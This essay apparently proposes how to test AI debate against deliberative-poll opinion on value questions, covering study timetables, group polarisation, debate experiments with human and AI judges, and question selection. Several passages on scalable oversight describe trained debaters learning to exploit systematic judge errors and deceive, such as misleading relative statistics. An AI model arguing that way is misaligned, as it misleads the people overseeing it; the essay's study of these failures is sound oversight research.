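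Researchers should check how the debaters appeal to values before any judge reads the transcripts. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared AI-generated debates on 60 topics with human competitive debates on the same topics, sorting the appeals under ten broad values such as security, tradition and benevolence. The AI debates covered at least as many values as the human ones, but spread their appeals more thinly within each turn. If Alice invokes comfort, freedom, innovation and kindness in a single turn, the judge may never see the conflict between comfort and honesty argued properly. A pilot would show whether telling debaters to develop one or two values at a time helps.

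### When to ask, and when to ask again

All arms should answer the first survey in the same week and the second over the same weekend. One workable timetable is:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | Everyone answers the first survey, and researchers assign people to arms |
| Week 4 | The briefing-only participants and the deliberators receive the booklet |
| Week 6, Friday to Sunday | Deliberators meet, judges read their debates or consultancies, and everyone then answers the second survey |
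| Week 14 | Everyone answers a third survey |
| Week 58 | Everyone answers a fourth survey |

The debate judges should not rate the proposals again just before they read, although they would in a study with an archived poll. No other arm would have that extra measurement, and the survey-only arm already accounts for changes between week 1 and week 6. Participants in every arm should answer the judges' either-or question as well as give the 0-to-10 ratings, so that the panel's choice can be compared directly with the debate verdicts.

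The later surveys matter because the effects of deliberation may not last. According to Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, researchers surveyed both groups from America in One Room three more times in late 2020, about a year after the event. PolicyEd's teaching page *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". Fishkin and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2021 that some effects dissipated while others remained. In particular, the deliberators differed dramatically from the control group in how they intended to vote in the 2020 presidential election. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, attribute that difference to greater civic engagement after the weekend.

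A panel's opinion at the end of a deliberation weekend may be temporary. It may fade because the weekend produced a passing enthusiasm, or because a year of partisan news wore down a well-founded judgement, and the surveys alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The second survey should still supply the main comparison, since it records people's views while the arguments are fresh. The later surveys show whether the effects of debate last as long as those of deliberation. A study that stopped in week 6 would miss a difference if, for example, both methods had moved opinion by eight points at that stage, but only one point remained in the debate arm by week 14, compared with six in the deliberation arm.

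The survey in week 14 also helps show how quickly opinions slip back. America in One Room surveyed people at the end of the event and then about a year later, so its data can't show whether this happened within weeks or over many months. The survey in week 58 allows a direct comparison with the one-year results from earlier polls.

### Checking that people deliberated

The study has no reference standard if the small groups only exchange slogans, however long they meet. *Deliberative Distortions?* treats deliberation as a matter of degree. Its definition requires "serious, open-minded, even-handed weighing of the merits", and some discussions come much closer to this than others.

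Political scientists have developed coding schemes for this purpose, such as the Discourse Quality Index, which grades how fully speakers justify their demands, among other things. A simpler measure would suit this study. Two coders who do not know how a group's opinions changed would read its transcript and mark, for every substantive contribution, whether the speaker gives a reason and whether the speaker deals with an argument for the other side. The group's score is the percentage of contributions in which the speaker does both. Someone who says "I'd hate to find out it was a machine" has given a reason. To count towards the score, the speaker would also have to consider, for example, that a lonely customer might prefer not to know, and explain why that does or does not change the conclusion.

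The researchers should set a minimum average score before the study begins. If the panel as a whole scores below it, they should not use its opinions as the standard. But they should keep individual groups with low scores in the main analysis. People who argue badly may differ from the rest in other ways, and removing them would undo the random assignment that made the arms comparable.

The score can miss a biased moderator or a group that two confident people dominate. Speaking times in the transcripts reveal domination, and a survey question can check for moderator bias. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) offers a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applies it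 to a large randomised deliberation.

Debate judges need a check too, because someone who skims 1,200 words in 30 seconds hasn't read the debate closely enough to judge it. The study should record their reading times and ask each judge to identify one argument from either side. As with the small groups, the main analysis should include judges who fail the check.

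## The case against using deliberated opinion as the standard

A sceptic can accept the five arms and the random assignment and still object to using a panel's views as the standard. The side-by-side study measures how far debate verdicts differ from those views, which is worth knowing only if the views deserve some authority. There are three main reasons to doubt that they do. A panel and a debate can reach the same wrong answer, a panel's views may depend on who happened to be on it, and the people who write the booklet and run the discussion may steer the result. Much of the evidence comes from research on juries and discussion groups that did not involve AI debate.

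### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose value questions have correct answers, and that on 100 of them a panel gets 80 right and debate judges get 70 right. How often the two agree depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are unrelated, they agree on about 62 questions. If the judges miss every question that the panel misses, plus ten more, they agree on 90. If they never miss the same question, they agree on 50. Debate is equally accurate in all three cases, so a researcher who reports 90% agreement as a success may partly be reporting shared mistakes.

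Debate and deliberation probably share some errors. Judges and deliberators both respond to arguments in words, and in either setting a slogan such as "people have a right to know" has an advantage over a case that takes five minutes to explain. The side-by-side study adds to the problem because the debaters get the same booklet as the deliberators. If the booklet leaves out an important consideration, both procedures may miss it.

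Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because a debate may bring up something the panel never considered. Suppose Bob points out that a company can shut down its companion app overnight, leaving a customer grieving for the chatbot. If nobody on the panel thought of this, the judges might reject the chatbot proposal by 85% to 15% while only 71% of the panel oppose it. The 14-point gap would then count against debate, even though a good argument caused it.

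Supporters of the comparison can investigate both problems. Some shared errors concern facts, such as how users react to the truth. Researchers can survey everyone's beliefs about this and check whether people with false beliefs favour one side. To test whether the panel missed a consideration, researchers can have a random half of the deliberators read Bob's point with Alice's best answer to it in the week 14 survey, then rate the proposal again. If this half moves towards the judges compared with the other half, the panel had overlooked something that its own members find relevant. If it doesn't, the judges probably gave the point more weight than people do after longer thought.

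Neither check can detect a prejudice about what matters if the judges and the panel share it. The objection stands on that point, so supporters have to limit their claim to the errors that a weekend of discussion can plausibly correct.

### Who is in the room

The largest experiments on this point concern punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members, all eligible for real jury service. They compared each jury's award with the median of the amounts its members had individually chosen before deliberating, and found that the juries' awards were systematically higher. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments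 for a lower one.

When the jurors judged severity on a rating scale instead of in dollars, deliberation pushed high ratings up and low ratings down. Individual jurors' dollar awards already varied unpredictably, and deliberation increased that variation instead of averaging it out. A defendant's penalty therefore depended even more on which jury heard the case.

The second set of experiments deliberately grouped like-minded people. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens in groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. All the groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On every issue the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Someone who judged debate by the deliberated opinion of a Boulder panel would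 therefore have reached a different conclusion from someone who used a Colorado Springs panel.

Psychologists call this effect group polarisation, and *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, describes the two standard explanations. According to social comparison theory, people adjust their opinions towards whatever the group seems to approve of. According to persuasive arguments theory, a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, and its members respond to the imbalance.

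The distinction matters because deliberative polls have a separate safeguard against each cause. The confidential final questionnaire should weaken social comparison, but it is not enough by itself because it can't supply arguments that participants never heard. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later account of the Colorado experiment, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike.

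Mixed groups expose people to arguments from more than one side. A deliberative poll draws its participants from the whole population and assigns them to groups at random, so it shouldn't produce groups as one-sided as those in Boulder and Colorado Springs. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 pairings of group and issue and found that groups didn't routinely move towards the nearer extreme. This is better evidence about deliberative polls than the Colorado experiment, which put 63 people in deliberately one-sided groups.

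However, random assignment can only mix the opinions that people bring. Before the 2023 forum, 23.4% of the American participants supported making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user. About 15% of groups of 13 drawn at random from people with those views would have contained at most one supporter. Organisers could instead use the first survey to put about three supporters in every group. That works for one or two central proposals, but not for dozens at once.

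Mixing also doesn't reduce the asymmetry that Sunstein and colleagues describe, because it comes from the arguments and not from who is on the jury. If one side of a proposal is easier to argue for, every well-mixed group will drift toward that side. Debate judges would probably drift the same way, which would be another case of a shared error that looks like agreement. The polls' 0-to-10 scale does at least rule out the very large figures that an open-ended dollar award allows.

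### Do separate panels agree?

The most direct way to test whether membership affects the outcome is to run the deliberation twice with different people and compare the results, but there is little evidence of this kind. The 2023 chatbot forum took place in four countries, but a difference between Brazil and Germany could reflect the countries rather than the procedure. The New Haven experiment is a closer test because its two halves were chosen randomly. They moved almost equally far towards tax sharing once each had discussed it. With fewer than 70 people in each half, the similarity is partly luck, but it is some evidence that the outcome doesn't depend heavily on who deliberates with whom.

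The jury results seem to show the opposite, and the difference in scale helps explain why. A jury is one small group that returns one award, whereas a deliberative poll averages over many groups. Suppose that the groups in a panel differ in their average final rating, purely because of who is in them, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The uncertainty from group membership is then 0.5 points in a study with one group, but about 0.09 points in the average of 30 groups. One noisy or domineering group therefore affects a poll's result much less than a jury's award.

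A side-by-side study could test this objection by dividing its deliberators into two panels that never meet. Their results would differ somewhat by chance. If each panel had 393 members and about 71% of the population would oppose the chatbot proposal after deliberating, sampling alone would often separate the results by several points, and by more than six about once in 20 attempts. The real range would be somewhat wider, because this calculation treats every participant as independent. Only gaps larger or more frequent than chance would produce would support the sceptics.

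### Who writes the booklet and runs the discussion

Averaging across groups does not remove a bias that comes from a booklet they all read. If the booklet gives one side the better examples, it will push all 30 groups toward that side, and it will do the same to a second panel. The same applies to a style of moderation that all the groups share.

Xia and colleagues compared two styles of AI facilitation in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. The "supportive" facilitator summarised the conversation, identified common ground and suggested compromises. The "deliberative" facilitator looked for a point of view missing from the discussion. It drew on profiles built from a national survey of more than 12,000 people, presented the absent person on a card, and argued from that person's position with evidence from a prepared library. Both facilitators used DeepSeek-V4.

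The participants were 16 master's students in four groups of four. Each group held two 15-minute text discussions, one with each facilitator. One discussion was about requiring homeowners to improve the energy performance of their buildings, and the other was about expanding wind power in the North Sea. Each three-minute round had two and a half minutes of free chat and half a minute for the AI's message.

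With the supportive facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members already opposed the policy. With the deliberative facilitator, most groups became more moderate. Participants also rated the deliberative facilitator higher for balancing the supply of arguments (5.17 against 3.98) and, by a smaller margin, for reducing social pressure (4.50 against 3.86).

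This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and even about its direction. Each group discussed a different policy with each facilitator, so the policy could also explain any difference between a group's two results. The groups also started from different average positions, and a group with an extreme starting average has more room to become moderate than to become more extreme. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive rather than conclusive. Still, the experiment shows a plausible way a well-meaning moderator could bias the standard by helping people find common ground, because in a lopsided group the common ground lies on one side.

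This criticism applies only slightly to the chatbot forum, where the software managed the queue of speakers and had no such role. It applies more to the shorter deliberation arm that a side-by-side study might add, if that arm uses the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground. Researchers who use it should check whether groups that start out lopsided become more so.

Organisers of deliberative polls already have advisory committees check the booklet, and they ask participants whether the moderator was biased. But participants who can spot a pushy moderator still can't notice an argument that nobody mentioned. A better reply is to have two teams with different sympathies each write a balanced booklet from the same evidence, then randomly assign the booklets to groups. The researchers could also randomly assign moderators or facilitation software.

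The result would show how to use deliberation as an imperfect reference standard. Suppose 65% of those who read one booklet end up against the chatbot proposal, 72% of those who read the other do, and 70% of debate judges decide against it. The judges are five points from one version of deliberation and two from the other. This would not show that debate departs from deliberation, because the two versions of deliberation are seven points apart. The gap between panels also helps set the noise ceiling, the highest agreement one could observe given the noise in both measurements.

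This reply covers only the influences that differ between the two versions. If both writing teams come from the same universities and read the same newspapers, their booklets may share a slant, and their agreement will reassure people more than it should.

### Testing debate where the answers are known

Sceptics can argue that researchers should instead test debate on questions that meet Irving and Askell's first requirement, known answers, and extrapolate from the results, because a panel's errors can't be detected without known answers. The best candidates are factual questions on which people already hold strong opinions, because these come closest to provoking the strong feelings of a dispute over values.

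In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. They ran 448 sessions of each kind, which took about 11 minutes on average.

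| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's final lead of ten points over consultancy was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Most of it came from the mainstream judges, and the lead of 4.7 points among sceptical judges could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Mainstream judges made that switch in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

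Debate's lead depends on what it is compared with, though. Combined figures from Rahman and colleagues show that judges in the consultancy condition finished with the correct answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and about 37% when the consultant argued against it. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, one that chose correctly more than about 70% of the time would match or beat debate. That is not a demanding standard for a good model on disputed facts. On value questions, nobody knows how often an AI adviser picks the right side, so researchers cannot tell which method would do better.

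Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also found a mixed result. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it freely. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did on the questions that the model had got wrong.

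*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account of when debate works on computer code and logic problems. All the judges were AI models. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to argue against its own assessment of the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, all with answers that a computer can check.

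The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Macro-F1 averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
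| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. They treat this as a well-supported hypothesis, not a law, because they tested only five pairings.

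*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their work, includes an example of what checking means. A program was supposed to build a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of points and a given total size for its branches. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the total for three points can never be below five, but the program would accept three. The judge worked through that case, found that the critic was right and rejected the program. In another debate, the critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero, but the judge invented a line of code that would have handled zero and approved the faulty program.

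Findings differ on how long such debates should be. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message supplied nearly all the benefit and that later rebuttals changed almost nothing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate for training models, reports that a weakened judge that also read the proposer's rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge that had not. For human judges, the rebuttals are probably worth keeping, particularly on value questions, where a reply often changes what the dispute is about.

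### From facts to values

In the debate over the tree-building program, the critic reduced a hard question to one small case that the judge could check without being an expert programmer. Elasky and colleagues think this is how debate helps. They chose code and logic because those tasks have answer keys, and they acknowledge that "the domains we care most about do not."

Part of the chatbot proposal can be broken down in the same way. Evidence can show whether users feel harmed when they discover the truth and whether a notice spoils the comfort, and Bob can catch Alice if she misreports a study. But agreeing on the evidence doesn't settle whether the comfort is worth the deception, and neither does any small test case. The first of the two conditions for debate to help is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it is unclear what that would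 mean for this question.

The COVID-19 debates raise the same doubt. In about two-thirds of them, the debaters relied on conflicting evidence, meaning facts that contradict the other side. They rarely told stories or appealed to empathy. On a value question, they would have less use for such facts and more for stories and appeals to empathy, and the experiment did not measure how those methods affect accuracy.

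Judges may do better on values than on facts because they have first-hand knowledge of their own priorities. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from an earlier, more encouraging study and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI did not. On facts, that advantage shrinks as models improve, but people may keep more of it on questions about their own priorities. However, this would help most with questions about what is good for the judge, and the chatbot proposal is about what companies may do to other people.

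Researchers could narrow the gap by planting known errors in value debates. In a random half of the debates over the chatbot proposal, one side would include an invented statistic, and the other would be free to challenge it. If the statistic wins votes even after a challenge, debate fails at the easier part of a value question. This test has a known correct answer, and it takes place in the setting where sceptics would otherwise have to extrapolate. Researchers would need to tell judges about the deception afterwards.

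Tests with known answers cost little compared with a panel and should come first, because a debate format that can't expose a false statistic doesn't justify taking up 400 people's weekend. But these tests don't replace the panel. Sceptics who generalise from code to values have to assume that people who can check a claim can also weigh two goods against each other. That is at least as large an assumption as the one they criticise, that people weigh goods better after a weekend of discussion.

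### Results that should change minds

The case against using deliberated opinion as the standard would be weaker if panels with separately written booklets and different moderators reached results that differed no more than expected by chance on nearly all proposals. It would be weaker still if deliberators who later read the debaters' new arguments mostly kept their views, since this would suggest that the panel had not missed much.

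If changing the booklet reverses the direction in which panelists' opinions shift on more than a few proposals, supporters of the comparison should stop using a single panel as the standard. A change in only the size of the shift would call for wider margins of error, but a reversal would mean that whoever wrote the booklet had decided whether the AI debate passed.

If judges reject the planted statistics as reliably in value debates as in purely factual ones, the sceptics' extrapolation becomes more credible, at least for the factual part of a dispute. But if judges reject a false figure about masks and accept one about chatbots because it supports the side they already favour, success on factual questions can't replace a test on values.

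## Choosing and wording the questions

If researchers choose or word the questions poorly, they could learn very little even with judges who match the panel perfectly. On many questions, the two groups would agree without any debate. On others, they would disagree only because the debaters defended a slightly different claim from the one the panel rated.

### What makes a question informative

If 60% of a panel oppose a proposal both before and after deliberating, debate judges will match the panel if 60% of them oppose it too, but so would people who had spent the time reading about travel. The question therefore cannot distinguish a good debate from no debate. It can still expose a bad one, such as a debate that raised opposition to 80% when a weekend of discussion had left it unchanged. A list therefore needs a few questions on which the panel's opinion will probably stay the same, but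 on most of them it should be likely to change. On the chatbot proposal, opposition rose by ten points in the 2023 forum, so judges who read nothing would probably show much less opposition than the panel, leaving a gap for a debate to close.

Reasonable people should still disagree about the question once they know the facts. It isn't enough that people change their minds, since they may do so only because they learned a fact. If nearly everyone who reads the booklet ends up on the same side, the question was mostly factual, and an answer key would test debate better than a panel could.

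The panel also has to be able to cover the question in the time available, which was roughly 20 minutes per proposal in America in One Room. Technical questions can still be suitable. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. They wanted topics that anyone could understand and quickly argue from either side, so they excluded the future of the Senate filibuster as too technical. That rule suits people who must start arguing almost at once, but it would remove some of the best questions from a comparison with a panel, because a booklet and a session with experts add most where people know little.

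Finally, the debaters must be able to argue both sides in good faith. Researchers can test this by showing each side's supporters the AI's case for their position. If people who want photo identification at polling stations don't recognise their reasons in Alice's case, a verdict against her may reflect the model's tendency to argue her side poorly.

### Drawing up the list

Researchers should first define the population of questions to which the results are meant to apply. The options vary widely. In the 2026 experiment reported in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, some participants discussed standard propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid", while others brought a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Personal decisions are a natural use for an AI adviser, but they have no common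 answer for a panel to reach, so public policy proposals are more suitable.

The population of questions can be large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used a politically balanced set of 707 issues, and each of its 76,977 participants discussed one of them with an AI. Debate judges could cover a list of that length, but a deliberation panel that spent 20 minutes on each issue would need about 236 hours, so researchers have to take a sample.

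Before sampling, the researchers should sort the questions by factual content, ties to party identity and how much they expect opinions to change. The table gives first guesses for four proposals from the archive that Hewitt and colleagues used.

| Proposal | Role of facts | Tie to party | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage new nuclear plants that minimise waste and safety risks | Large | Weak | High |
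| Require photo identification, obtained with proof of citizenship, to vote | Large | Strong | Low |
| Fine people who don't vote | Small | Weak | High |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing users | Small | Weak | Low |

A pilot survey can replace the guesses with measurements. Researchers can gauge the role of facts by asking opponents of the chatbot proposal whether they would still oppose it if users turned out not to mind being deceived. If most would, the disagreement is mainly about values. The gap between the average Republican's answer and the average Democrat's measures how closely a question is tied to party. The list should include some questions with a wide gap because, as Hewitt and colleagues note, deliberative polls can reduce polarisation on complex policies but not necessarily on symbolic issues tied to identity.

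Expected movement is harder to measure. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), people rated an issue from −5 to 5 before and after reading an argument, and those who began near neutral changed more than those with entrenched views. The share of people who are undecided or near the middle is therefore a reasonable predictor, but it can mislead. Only about 16% of the American participants were undecided or near the middle on the chatbot proposal before the 2023 forum, so the table lists its expected movement as "low", yet opposition rose by ten points. The classes don't need to be right every time, because they are meant to spread the sample over different kinds of question.

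Salvi and colleagues provide a model for the pilot. They had 20 crowdworkers rate each of 60 topics from 1 to 5 for agreement, prior knowledge and ease of debate. They measured how unanimous the workers were (the difference between the number who agreed and the number who disagreed) and how strong their opinions were (the average distance from the midpoint, 3). They dropped the ten most unanimous topics, then the 20 that were hardest to debate, and sorted the remaining 30 into three groups by strength. The weakest group included whether to keep the penny in circulation, and the strongest included the use of race in college admissions.

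Both measures are necessary because the unanimity score is zero whether all 20 workers choose the midpoint or ten agree strongly and ten disagree strongly. The strength score is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. A study with a panel should add a second round of ratings from people who have read a draft of the booklet. An even split among people who have read nothing may disappear once they learn the facts, and a lopsided result may mean only that few people have heard the other side.

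The pilot should also check that people understand the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science in which the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. Judges who read a finished transcript can't ask what a term means, so the wording has to be clear on its own.

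Sorting the questions in three ways, with two levels each, gives eight classes. Researchers should draw questions at random within each class, and weight the results by class size if they want an average for the whole population of questions. The number of questions they need depends on costs as well as statistics. They should also group near-duplicates before drawing, because a sample with many near-duplicates would be less varied than it looked. For example, five of the 65 archived proposals are about whether to "dramatically accelerate" a form of renewable energy, and three are about ranked-choice voting in different elections.

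Researchers should publish the list of questions, their exact wording and a few randomly drawn reserve questions before collecting data. They may replace a question if, for example, Congress settles it, but not because the debates on it went badly.

### Why past movement is a poor filter

We learn little about debate from questions on which nobody changes their mind, but selecting the proposals with the largest shifts in finished polls introduces a bias. A recorded shift is partly noise, and the largest shifts tend to be those that chance has exaggerated.

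For example, suppose true shifts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points, and sampling noise adds an error with a standard deviation of three. The reliability of the recorded shifts is then 25/(25 + 9), or about 74%. If both follow a bell curve, proposals with a recorded shift of 12 points have a true shift of about nine on average. Debate judges who reproduced the true shift perfectly would appear to fall about three points short, and researchers might conclude that debate moves people less than deliberation.

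A list of questions on which opinion moved a lot is also unrepresentative. It favours unfamiliar subjects, like the tax sharing that moved opinion in New Haven, over those on which people have heard the arguments for years. It also leaves out questions on which a panel's opinion doesn't change, which are the ones that can show whether debate moves people when it shouldn't. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing recent proposals on stable topics.

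Sorting by expected movement has a similar aim but doesn't create the same problem, provided the forecast uses only baseline views and pilot data. If researchers want to use a past panel's movement, they can split its members at random into two halves, use one half to sort the proposals, and compare the debates only with the other half. The noise in the two halves is independent, so a chance result in one doesn't carry over to the other. This requires each participant's answers, not just published averages.

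### Random samples and rare failures

A random sample of questions shows how well debate matches deliberation on average, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious failures. If judges get 20 of 1,000 questions badly wrong, a random sample of 50 will miss all 20 more than a third of the time.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers what happens if people answer at most a small fraction, ε, of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones. The questions here are the small ones a judge has to settle at the end of a line of argument. Debaters influence which of these come up, and debaters trained to win are more likely to find the ones people get wrong. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters lead them to. A judge could be right on 98% of the normal questions and wrong on most of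 those the debaters lead them to.

Bob might learn, for instance, that judges overreact to relative increases. "Complaints about undisclosed chatbots have doubled" sounds alarming even if the rate rose from one user in 100,000 to two. An untrained debater would make such a claim occasionally, but a debater rewarded for winning would look for one in every debate, so an error that used to affect a few verdicts would affect most of them. A study with untrained debaters could find excellent average agreement without revealing this problem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, because it would miss the lies that practised debaters learn to tell.

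Irving proposes a partial remedy in which Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob may overwrite the human's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai doubts how much this helps, since Bob could overwrite the few answers that matter to the case. The objection seems especially serious for value questions. Much of the chatbot proposal depends on whether comfort outweighs honesty, so Bob would need to overwrite only that answer, whereas a claim about a drug's safety may depend on many independent findings.

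Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε, the judges' error rate, without correct answers to compare with. Irving replies that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide "some purchase on ε". A panel that deliberates at length is such a team, so comparing judges' verdicts with the panel's answers is one way to estimate ε, if the panel really is more accurate. But the estimate applies only to the questions and debaters in the study.

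Researchers should therefore also search for failures. They could generate 20 debates on each question, find the debates that move pilot judges furthest, and look for arguments that work on many topics. They could also look for unstable questions, where, for example, one transcript leaves 40% of judges opposed and another leaves 75%. A panel would then deliberate on the dozen or so most suspicious questions. A new group of judges would read the debates, because results that are extreme in one group tend to be less extreme in the next.

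The results of the search should stay separate from those of the random sample. Six bad failures among 12 suspicious questions don't mean that debate fails half the time. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that debate is safe either, since a better debater might have succeeded.

### Writing two sides of one question

The chatbot forum asked how strongly people would oppose or support making chatbots "as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed". Having Alice argue for humanlike chatbots and Bob argue against them would be a careless two-sided version of this question, because Bob's side would not represent people who support humanlike chatbots only if the user is informed. At least 33% of the forum's American participants ended up with that view.

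A better version is "Should AI chatbots be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed?" Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and the note that defines "informed" appears beneath the question. Bob doesn't have to offer an alternative. He can argue that chatbots should not be humanlike at all, or that they may be humanlike if the user knows, because both arguments support answering no.

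The archive also contains questions that already have two sides, but they make worse debates. One contrasts people who think chatbots should never be humanlike with people who think they should be as humanlike as possible, which leaves out everyone in between. Another is whether people may use chatbots to help with their relationships without the other person knowing, or only if that person knows, so someone who objects to the practice altogether has no side to choose.

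The debaters' instructions should keep their positions from merging. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit an ambiguity and say the same thing in different words. On a value question, the instructions should still allow concessions. For example, Bob can admit that deception comforts some people and still argue that it is wrong.

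### What to ask the judge

Asking people who argued better is different from asking what they now think. Visitors to the website debate.org voted on six criteria, one of which was who "made more convincing arguments", and *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) used that vote to identify winners. This is a sensible choice for studying argument as a skill, but deliberative polls never ask participants who spoke best.

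*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports a 2025 debate experiment on subjective questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, but the AI judge tended to rate their arguments against those views as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Human judges may behave differently, but a study that asked judges only who argued better could reach the opposite conclusion from one that asked what they believed.

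The main measure should therefore be the judge's own opinion, on the same 0-to-10 scale as the panel. Judges should also say which answer is right, since AI debate needs a winner, but a binary choice loses a lot of information. The table shows three hypothetical changes in opinion among 100 people. Ratings below 5 count as opposition and ratings above 5 as support.

| What changes | Change in average rating | Change in support |
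|---|---|---|
| 60 people soften from 1 to 4 | +1.8 | None |
| 20 people move from 4 to 6 | +0.4 | +20 points |
| 25 people move from 2 to 0, and 25 from 8 to 10 | None | None |

In the first row, a large change of opinion doesn't affect the binary result, while in the second, a small one changes it by 20 points. In the third, people become more extreme on both sides, and neither number shows it. With the full ratings, researchers can also calculate the spread. One chart by Hewitt and colleagues uses a compromise, counting 0 to 3 as opposition, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 to 10 as support, and leaving out "don't know" answers. The three groups keep the middle visible, but leaving out "don't know" answers hides people who make up their minds, as some did at the chatbot forum.

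The order of the questions may matter too. A judge who has just declared Bob right may lower the rating to be consistent. Researchers can check for this by having half the judges give the rating first and the other half give the verdict first.

### Questions with known answers

The list should also include a few factual questions in the same format for both the debate judges and the panel. If the judges do poorly on these, their agreement with the panel on value questions is less reassuring, and if the panel does poorly, its answers are a doubtful standard for assessing the debate verdicts.

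Panels could fail this check. Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four judges read a factual debate and then discuss it for three to ten minutes, and accuracy barely changed (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after). Panels that spend a weekend with a booklet and experts may well do better, but researchers should measure this rather than assume it.

A good check question is one that many people get wrong for an identifiable reason, such as a broader misconception. Carro and colleagues paired each specific claim with a misconception of this kind. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen claims about COVID-19 for plausible wrong answers, reliable sources and the absence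 of stylistic clues, among other things, and then made the final selection by hand. The resulting claims were hard enough that people's accuracy could either improve or get worse.

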